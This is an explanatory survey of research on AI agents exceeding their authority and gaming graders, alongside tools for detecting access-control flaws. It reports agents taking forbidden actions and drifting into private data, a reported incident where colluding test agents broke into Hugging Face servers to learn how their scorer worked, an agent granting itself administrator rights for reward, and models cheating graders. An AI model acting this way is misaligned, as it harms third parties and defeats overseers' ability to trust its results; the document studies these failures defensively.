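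The agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. Some agents took forbidden actions and still did not finish. For example, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

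Zhang, Li and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The figure doesn't support that claim for everyday use, because every benchmark task is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and each contains something that pushes the agent to overstep again. But the benchmark misses some overstepping, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract.

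### Pressure, reasoning and asking first

In some tasks, a malicious outsider pressures the agent by planting a document that contains instructions to take the forbidden action or a forged approval. In others, the pressure comes from ordinary conditions: a vague instruction, an expired instruction still in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one.

The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. All four models showed the same pattern. This may be because developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, while an expired instruction from the user looks much like a current one. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they included only two kinds of attack.

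Another comparison used 91 pairs of tasks in which the forbidden action either did or didn't cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. The rate of overstepping was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, which is not a reliable difference. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overstepping. A safety test that checked only for damage would have missed that share, as it would miss what happened to Emily.

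More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Across combinations of model and harness, changes ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that hasty reading of the request was not the main cause, since extra reasoning should have helped if it were.

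Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the simulated user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. The user's answers may have stopped some of them. But agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and they might have respected it there anyway. The adjustment accounted for broad subject areas such as travel or finance, not for differences between individual tasks. An experiment that required agents to ask in a random half of the runs would give a clearer answer.

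The simulated user was also always available, and its intentions never changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that real people can give inconsistent instructions, be unavailable or tire of confirming things. They want studies with real users before anyone concludes that asking the user reduces overstepping.

### When the unauthorized step is useful

Deleting Emily's promotions did not help with the task she had set. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied cases in which the unauthorized step looks helpful. They call it "authorization drift" when an agent exceeds its permissions in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker telling it to. The agent may read data or use tools it shouldn't, widen the task, or continue after the work should have ended.

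In one example, a user asks an agent to write a follow-up email. The supplied contact record is enough for this, but the agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox for extra material.

The benchmark contains 648 cases, each with a permitted path that is sufficient but takes some effort, and a tempting, unauthorized shortcut. Details in the data the agent receives along the way make the shortcut seem natural but never instruct the agent to take it.

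Cao and colleagues tried each case eight times, using two models. They used an automatic check to accept a case only if at least one run included all the required steps and at least two runs took a shortcut, and they revised cases that failed. This selection makes high rates of drift likely, and the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use.

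They then tested 13 models and collected 25,207 trajectories, including some from more elaborate agent set-ups. The table shows results for the standard set-up. A "clean" run completed the task without drift.

| Models | Completed the task | Drifted | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models | 27–63% | 3–17% | 25–53% |
| Three Mistral models and MiniMax M2.7 | 71–83% | 24–39% | 43–63% |
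| Five Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90–93% | 43–61% | 37–53% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. A Mistral model had the highest rate of clean runs, 63%, but completed fewer tasks than any Qwen model. A low drift rate can also mean that an agent did very little and so had few chances to overstep. The Llama model that drifted in only 3% of runs completed just 27% of its tasks. Separating planning from execution cut one Qwen model's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but it also cut the share of drift-free runs that completed the task from 94% to 23%.

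Drift was usually avoidable, since at least one model produced a clean run for 86% of the tasks analysed. But a person who checked 20 of the cases judged the permitted path workable in only 14.

Some of the measured drift may also reflect disagreement about what the user wanted. This benchmark's limits on what an agent may do come partly from unwritten professional norms. An AI model drafted the scenarios, including the list of unauthorized steps. Most people would object to an agent searching a manager's mailbox for a routine email, but other cases may be less clear. AuthorizationBench has a somewhat firmer basis, because its original forbidden actions come from reported cases.

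### How the two benchmarks compare

In both benchmarks, agents used access they had not been granted, even with no attacker involved and when they could have finished the task without it. The rates aren't comparable, because Cao and colleagues selected cases in which a model had already tried the shortcut.

The two studies' results also differ on whether more capable agents overstep more. In AuthorizationBench, configurations that completed more tasks were no more likely to overstep. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Three of the four models in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of their tasks, which leaves little variation, while Cao and colleagues included models that failed most of theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 95% of its tasks and had the lowest rate of overstepping in any configuration, which is at least evidence that a capable agent doesn't have to overstep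 more than a weak one.

Neither benchmark involved training, but the drift figures suggest what a grader that checked only the finished work would reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs, but only 40% of its runs were clean. About 57% of the runs that such a grader passed would therefore include unauthorized steps. In training, the grader would not discourage those steps. If a shortcut made success more likely, the reward would reinforce it, just as it reinforces the three-row Easter table.

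### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents were instructed to use only that weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and trajectories, and reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

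Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues explain that it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited, and that the test's developers had included some that couldn't be. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that it could not get the flag through the weakness specified in its task, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

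Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the target programs. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI had not implemented a check on how flags were obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scorer would also check their trajectories and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for another gap to exploit.

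Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for data showing how the scorer worked. They used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on the servers and copy private data and code. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

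The credentials worked, but neither their owners nor Hugging Face had given the agents permission to use them. In AnonVul, the benchmark of business-logic flaws, agents often failed because they hadn't worked out who should be denied what. Here, many agents stated the rule correctly and then broke it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

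Ethical doubts occasionally affected what the agents did. One agent refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Wijk and colleagues found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### What each source shows about motive

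Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its staff had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out the order of events and which credentials were stolen, but they could not tell why the attacker wanted the credentials or which AI model it was using. Hugging Face treated the incident as an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

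Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and reported that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of motive because they could read the models' written reasoning. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in task solutions or the trajectories of earlier agents. Agents could have more than one motive, but the main one seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or trajectories for about 30. Many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which would make an answer key less useful to them than knowledge of the scorer.

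These figures are rough. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators didn't have time to check it in detail. The two main motives are also hard to separate, because an agent might want an earlier trajectory to see how the scorer had treated it. Some trajectories were incomplete or contained passages that agents had altered.

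OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

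In that task, the machine's permissions allowed something the designers didn't want, the grader accepted it, and the reward made the agent more likely to try it again. This is a plausible origin for the later behaviour, but the rise during training doesn't prove it, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without such rewards.

OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. AuthorizationBench found no overall effect of reasoning effort, but its runs had a five-minute limit and always offered a permitted way to finish. An agent with several days to work on an impossible task has much more opportunity to use extra effort to look for other routes.

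### Reward hacking, helpfulness or intrusion

OpenAI classifies the incident as reward hacking. The term fits the agents' aim well, which was to get passing scores for work they hadn't done. Whether they succeeded is less clear, because many of them stopped running before they could submit anything, apparently because an outside process ended them.

The incident was also an intrusion, because Hugging Face had not allowed the agents to read its private data. A motive connected with a test score doesn't change that. The incident can be both reward hacking and an intrusion because the first depends on what OpenAI wanted its test to reward and the second on whom Hugging Face wanted to let in.

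Excessive helpfulness toward the user is a poor explanation for the agents' behaviour, because they had explicit instructions and often recognised that they were exceeding them. But they did help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group, which is hard to explain as the pursuit of their own scores. OpenAI believes this cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. Several of these agents already believed they could no longer pass, however, so they were risking less than it might seem.

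The two benchmarks provide much weaker evidence about motive, because they score what agents did, not why. Cao and colleagues found that reading too much data was the most common kind of drift. They consider this consistent with an agent gathering more context to be helpful, but say their comparison can't identify the cause. Emily's agent may have been trying to save her time or may have misread "suggest".

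A model's tendency to cheat on tests may also be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary errands. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. Yet the model had the lowest rate of overstepping in AuthorizationBench. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were very different and AuthorizationBench gave the model no test score to maximize.

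## Detecting gaps by comparing runs and attacking the grader first

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face after it happened. To find a gap before anyone exploits it, a tester must recognise a wrong result, usually without a full statement of what the designers intended.

Metamorphic testing checks how the results of several runs relate to each other instead of comparing each result with a known answer. For example, on a map without one-way streets, the shortest route between two towns has the same length in both directions. If a route planner gives 40 kilometres one way and 45 the other, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the real distance. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to explain the method.

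On the invoicing site, Ana and Ben should get different results when they request invoice 1042. For the Easter function, a tester can check that the dates for any two years are a whole number of weeks apart, since Easter always falls on a Sunday. The three-row table fails this check for 2024 and 2027 because it has no date for 2027. The check does not catch a program that returns the wrong Sunday for 1981.

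### Comparing two users

Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues built a tool that explores a website from two accounts, say Ana's and Ben's, and records which addresses the site's pages offer to each. If the pages offer an address to Ana but not to Ben, the tool requests it as Ben and compares the two responses. Identical responses suggest that Ben can open a page meant only for Ana. This check is one of 76 relations in the tool's catalogue. On Jenkins and Joomla, two widely used open-source web systems, the tool detected 85% of the vulnerabilities the researchers were looking for, and at most 0.19% of the inputs it generated caused a false alarm.

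*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) presents a scanner that makes such comparisons for individual records. The tester supplies logins for two accounts, such as Ana's and Ben's. The scanner reads the service's interface specification to find pairs of requests, one that lists a user's records and one that fetches a single record. It retrieves both users' lists, then requests every record on Ben's list but not Ana's while logged in as Ana, and does the reverse as Ben. It reports a flaw if the server signals success and returns a record with the requested number. Checking the number prevents false alarms from servers that send an error message with a success code.

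Barach tested the scanner, AuthProbe, on two small job-application services written for the purpose, one faulty and one corrected. The faulty one imitates a flaw in McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. In 2025, two researchers found they could open other McHire applicants' records by changing a number. The flaw potentially exposed about 64 million records, though the vendor disputes the scale. With two accounts and three applications in each, AuthProbe found all six forbidden reads in the faulty service and reported nothing in the corrected one. The comparison therefore works on the flaw Barach had in mind, but real services have more complicated rules.

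In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock opened two accounts on each of 100 live websites, performed the same actions with both, and then swapped record identifiers between the accounts' requests. Because the researchers owned both accounts, a successful swap exposed nobody else's data. They identified 584 points where a site might need an access check. Thirty of these, on 15 sites, gave an improper response, and the researchers confirmed 19, on seven sites, as exploitable flaws. The comparison produced good leads, but more than a third didn't end in a confirmed flaw.

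A response can also fail to show what the server did. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that reported success after a request to change a nonexistent administrator's record, although it had changed nothing. Another application replied with a redirect and no clear message when a user exploited a flaw in its page for deleting accounts. The paper's fuzzer therefore checks whether the swapped identifier appears in the commands that the application sends to its database. It detected 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones. An outside tester can't use this method, because it requires changes to the server.

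### When sharing looks like a flaw

AuthProbe infers the designers' intent from the application's own lists. If an invoice is missing from Ana's list, the scanner treats the invoice as off-limits to her. Suppose Ben sends Ana a link to invoice 1042 so she can check a charge. The site allows this on purpose but doesn't add the invoice to her list, so AuthProbe would wrongly report a flaw.

Barach's test services have no sharing, so the evaluation could not reveal this problem. Sahin and colleagues raised the same objection to the fuzzing rule that no user may access another's records. The scanner also checks only the record's number, not how much of the record the site returns, so it would flag a site that shows strangers a public summary and reserves the full record for the owner.

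The scanner makes the opposite error when the flaw is in the list itself. If the site shows every customer all the invoices, 1042 is on Ana's list as well as Ben's, and AuthProbe has nothing to test. Barach acknowledges that a list that misstates ownership would distort the results, but suggests the discrepancy would itself be worth reporting. The published scanner would not report it, because the two lists would agree.

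### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

A tester comparing two users expects different results, whereas a useful test of a grader often checks that two versions of a task get the same verdict.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary grader applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can pass without finding any pattern by writing that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, which only lists the cases the grader checks, as the three-row Easter table did.

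The researchers' method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, checks the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars. Train 0 might become t1, while red cars stay red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train that no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The check needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose reasoning they can't see.

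Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles once. The table shows how many of its answers were shortcuts.

| Model | 500 easier puzzles | 500 harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 0 |

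Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder puzzles, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it was allowed to reason more. Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. GPT-5 wrote one that looked like a general rule, but its condition was a list of particular cars.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Every model that took shortcuts had this training, although for OpenAI's models this is presumed, because the company doesn't publish its methods. The training evidently doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since the OLMo-3 models had it too and took none. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

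To test the cause more directly, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the ordinary grader and the other with rewards from the renaming check. For the copy trained with the ordinary grader, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero.

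The experiment was run only once with each grader, and it measured only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that listed every feature of each eastbound train could still pass after the renaming without capturing a general pattern, just as a longer table can pass more Easter tests.

### Testing the grader with spoiled answers

A tester can apply the same reasoning to the grader. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, tests its grader by changing a correct solution in ways known to either keep it correct or make it wrong, then checking whether the grader's verdicts match. The paper's training experiments showed why such checks matter. With an early version of the grader, an agent learned to insert text resembling complex code into its answers, which led the AI judge to accept wrong ones.

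Rajan ran a similar test on graders for 40 scientific tasks. The test produced 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when other values were missing.

AI models that set out to cheat on these tasks had not exploited any of the five weaknesses. Rajan suggests that attackers look for shortcuts an agent could take, while spoiled answers reveal loose tolerances and values the grader never reads. Four of the five graders were easy to fix. The fifth accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and only a subject expert can decide how large an error that task should allow.

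### Fuzzing a grader before training

Another option is to keep the answer the same and compare two graders. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a fuzzer that generates many answers, most of them wrong, and gives each one to a faulty grader and a stricter one. If only the faulty grader accepts an answer, it was probably wrong to accept it. For example, one faulty maths grader takes the first number it finds, so it accepts a response that mentions the right number first but gives a different final answer.

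The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other programs) and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none of them. Little can be inferred from these rates about how often ordinary graders fail, because the faults were deliberate and the fuzzer built its answers to trigger them. The strict graders had checks aimed at those same faults, so they could still accept other kinds of wrong answer.

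The small examples show more about which repairs help and how easily a search finds a fault. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the maths grader's false-acceptance rate from 83% to 23%. A search through a fixed set of prepared maths answers found one that fooled the faulty grader within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. The search didn't use a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would find the same fault in training.

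The paper also tested existing open-source software. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that the paper counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether the checker was wrong to accept them depends on what the designers wanted. A tool for checking the format of structured data rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not read any of them, so the test provided no evidence that it could recognise a wrong one.

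Zhang made the same kind of comparison with answers that a model had written naturally. For each training problem, Zhang took 16 answers from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which problems would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly), or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. The count did not predict whether training on these wrongly accepted answers would do harm.

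### Which grading errors do harm

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the harm as well. They tested on access-control policies, each of which allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can check them all and determine exactly which features were responsible for each decision.

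The model's task is to explain a decision by citing the responsible features. The true reward combines precision *P*, the share of cited features that were responsible, with recall *R*, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited:

true reward = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. If three features settled the decision and the model cites those three plus five others, then *P* is 3/8, *R* is 1, and the reward is about 0.55.

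The researchers then built worse graders. One checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It gives the explanation with eight features full marks, because extra features can't make a sufficient set insufficient. Before training any model, they tested each grader on pairs of explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, which is how often it scores the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average, and called graders whose average was too high "optimistic".

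They used each grader to train a model with 4 billion parameters, which started with a true score of 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
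| Misreads each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |

With the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of features it cited rose from about six to 7.5, and the grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

The grader that checked only the decision had a much higher selection error but did less damage. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so almost every explanation got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore estimate the damage to the true score as

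damage ≈ *β* × selection error × share of steps with a training signal.

The factor *β* was 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for graders that scored too low. A likely reason is that scoring too high rewards bad behavior that the model can learn, while scoring too low mostly fails to reward good answers.

The researchers fitted the formula after seeing the results, so they repeated the experiment with different software and models. Optimistic graders again did more harm for the same selection error. Compared with exact grading, the sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by more than two standard errors in only seven. The drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore identify a risky grader, at least for small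 models on this kind of task, but it can't predict how much damage the grader will do.

The outdated policy, with a single rule deleted, changed the allow-or-block decision in as many as 10.1% of all combinations. In a real access check, errors on that scale could let many people open records they shouldn't see. But when used as a grader, the outdated policy still nearly always ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training with it did no measurable harm.

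### Repairing graders by attacking them

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how many graders AI models could fool. They asked three models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work and without seeing the graders' code. An AI judge confirmed exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. People checked the first 49 of the judge's confirmations and found no mistakes.

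Many tasks had several independent weaknesses. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed the task by faking the installed software, the running process or the program that reports the sizes. A fix that detected the fake software would have left the other two routes open.

The researchers' repair method first moves the grader to a separate workspace, where the agent can't tamper with it, and transfers only the files needed for grading. An AI model that can read the grader's code then tries to cheat. If it succeeds, another model proposes a repair, and the first model attacks the repaired grader. This repeats for up to 15 rounds.

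A repair must pass three checks: a reviewer must confirm that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task, all known honest solutions must still pass, and a new model must be able to solve the task from the original instructions. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but excluded a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The new solution failed, and the system revised the repair.

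GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, repaired 102 tasks. The researchers then tested the repaired tasks with stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as percentages of attempts.

| Version of the grader | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating succeeded, code hidden | Cheating succeeded, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Moved to a separate workspace | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
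| Repaired once, using a collection of attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Repaired repeatedly | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Repaired repeatedly, without the three checks | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair because some weaknesses appeared only after others were fixed. On one task, an attack disabled a helper function that the tests relied on. The repair introduced a new helper, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or skipped tests. Claude Opus 5 beat the version repaired only once in all three attempts, but the final version withstood all three. The SocioHack plans that reworded an old trick exposed the same weakness in narrow patches.

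Even after repeated repairs, cheating succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when the model could read the grader's code. Agents don't normally have that access, but developers can't assume the code will stay secret.

The three checks protected honest solutions well on these tasks, which the researchers had chosen partly because GPT-5.6 Luna could solve them. On a second set of 155 tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cause of the drop is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues counted an honest attempt as successful whenever the grader accepted it. The drop may come from rejecting valid solutions, from catching mistakes that the original grader missed, or from both.

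Rajan found that AI judges are unreliable at checking repairs. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that new tests had closed the gap in seven of eight tasks. When Rajan ran the tests on both the reference fix and the exploits, only one of the seven repairs worked. A later version of the process, which required each test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong one, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

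### How well comparison transfers

Comparison works in both domains wherever someone knows a relation that must hold, but that relation is usually harder to find for a grader. On the invoicing site, one relation between owners and strangers covers every private invoice, and the site already stores most of the information needed to check it. A grader usually needs a relation suited to its task. Renaming trains exposes a shortcut because a train's name has nothing to do with its direction. Renaming the years wouldn't work in the Easter task, because the date depends on the year.

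Repeatedly attacking a grader and fixing the flaws found is a method that carries over to access control with fewer changes. Moving the grader to a separate workspace is ordinary security practice, and the rule that honest solutions must still pass matches Liu and colleagues' requirement that an access control repair leave legitimate requests working.

In both domains, comparison fails when the runs share a mistake. AuthProbe finds nothing if Ana's and Ben's lists both show every invoice, and a fuzzer finds nothing if the strict grader has the same fault as the lenient one. The hardening study has a similar weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether attacks, including its own, had succeeded. If it failed to flag some of its own tricks as cheating, the measured success rate would be too low. A tester can reduce this risk by using information from outside the comparison, for example by running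 held-out tests or asking someone who knows which invoices Ben meant to share.

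## Detecting gaps by checking behaviour against a stated or inferred boundary

A tester who compares Ana's and Ben's responses can spot a flaw without a full statement of who may do what. Another approach is to define what the designers allow and check each action against that boundary. A developer of the invoicing site might state the rule that only an invoice's owner may open it, or a tool might infer the same rule from the customer number on every invoice in the database.

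### Writing the rules into the code

Fuzzers can recognise memory errors because sanitizers detect them in any program. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a sanitizer for the rules of a single application. Developers add short annotations to the application's code to specify rules, such as that a section may run only for administrators or that a password must not reach a log file in readable form. While a fuzzer sends requests, a monitor watches the running program and makes it crash whenever it breaks one of these rules, and the fuzzer detects this like any other crash.

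An annotation can catch a fault that its author doesn't know about. In one example, a program uses a filter to avoid fetching pages from certain websites, but a standard library function misreads some addresses, so the filter lets them through. An annotation that forbids connections to those sites still catches the fault, because the monitor checks the program's network activity and doesn't rely on the filter.

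Wang and colleagues tested the tool, Anota, on 47 known flaws in Python software. The researcher who wrote the annotations knew what type each flaw was but hadn't read the report describing it. After 24 hours of fuzzing per application, Anota had detected 43. It missed two of the other four because the researcher didn't know the policy. The researcher did not recognise an insecure default setting as the problem in one application, and did not understand another's permission system well enough to annotate it. In the other two cases the annotations were adequate, but the fuzzer never created the right conditions, such as a valid invitation to open an account.

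A separate test used 35 flaws in four deliberately vulnerable applications. The fuzzer found all 35 with annotations and none without them, even when the researchers gave it the exact inputs that trigger the flaws. Better searching would not have helped, because without annotations the fuzzer had no oracle, or way to tell that a behaviour was a flaw.

The researchers then turned to 60 popular projects, spent about an hour annotating each, and skipped any they couldn't understand in that time. They found 22 new flaws, 17 of which received identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They also raised two false alarms. In one, an application appeared to leak a login token by writing it to a log file, but the application had already cancelled the token. Written rules can also be wrong, especially when an outsider writes them.

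One objection to using annotations to find a missing access check is that whoever writes the annotation must already have thought of the check. In a user study, 11 people each annotated six unfamiliar applications, and their annotations caught the known flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the 11 failures involved the same missing access check. Wang and colleagues concede that this flaw is a poor target for their tool, because a developer who knows that something needs protection can simply protect it. Annotations are more useful when many routes lead to the same data, because a single rule can then catch a check missing from any of them.

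### Inferring rules from the application

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications*, tried to spare developers this work. They studied 101 BOLA flaws in open-source applications and found that each involved one of four kinds of missing check. The way the database is organised gives a clue to each kind.

| Pattern | Who may act on a record | Clue in the database | Flaws |
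|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The user it belongs to | Each record names one user | 63 |
| Membership | Members of a group, such as a forum | A separate table pairs users with groups | 7 |
| Hierarchical | Whoever controls the larger record it belongs to | Each record names a parent record | 9 |
| Status | Users, but only while the record is in a certain state | A column holds a state such as "open" or "closed" | 22 |

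BolaRay looks for these clues and then checks whether the code verifies the relationship before each access. Many databases don't declare how their tables are linked, so the tool also works out links from the queries in the code. In 25 applications it reported 193 real flaws, 178 of them new, and 54 false alarms, so about 22% of its reports were wrong.

The relationships between records in a database are only indirect evidence of what the designers allow, which is why BolaRay treated "liking" another user's article as a violation. BolaZ, a tool by Wu and colleagues, instead infers the rule from how record numbers pass through an application. Suppose one page lists Ana's invoices and passes the number she selects to a second page, which downloads the invoice. BolaZ treats the database query behind the list as the definition of what she may download. Across 94 types of request in ten projects,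 it recovered 87% of these permitted ranges with one false positive, and it found 35 new flaws. But it relies on the application's own lists, so it shares AuthProbe's weakness when a list shows too much.

Tools can also infer permissions from normal traffic, but if Ana has already opened Ben's invoice in that traffic, her access looks normal. The method in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) excludes such direct evidence, so that a successful but unauthorized request doesn't count as evidence that it was allowed.

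### Borrowing rules from mature programs

If an application never enforces a rule, its code may contain no trace of it. In *LogicScan*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the rule in other programs. They study smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. They started with 817,772 Ethereum contracts and kept 43,749 that had been running for a long time and had handled many transactions, assuming that use had tested them.

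A language model summarises the checks that each function in these contracts makes before it acts. To examine a new function, LogicScan retrieves up to five functions that do a similar job in the same line of business. It keeps the checks that most of those functions share and asks a language model whether the new function makes them too.

The paper's main example is Euler Finance, a lending platform that lost about $197 million in March 2023. One of its functions let users give away tokens that served as security for their loans. It checked that users had enough tokens to give, but not that they could still cover their debts afterwards. Established lending contracts check this before a withdrawal, which also reduces a borrower's security.

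LogicScan found 177 of 204 known flaws in two collections of vulnerable contracts and raised 75 false alarms. A language model without the borrowed rules found 95 and raised 423 false alarms. On 200 widely used contracts that the researchers treated as free of such flaws, LogicScan raised 18 false alarms.

Gao and colleagues found that 38 of the 75 false alarms were valid designs that differed from the majority. For example, most contracts for trading digital collectibles stop owners from naming themselves as their own authorised agents. LogicScan flagged a contract that allowed this, although it was harmless and within the official standard. In another 20 cases, another function or the programming language already enforced the rule. Gao and colleagues therefore treat a missing rule as a reason for a person to look, not as proof of a flaw.

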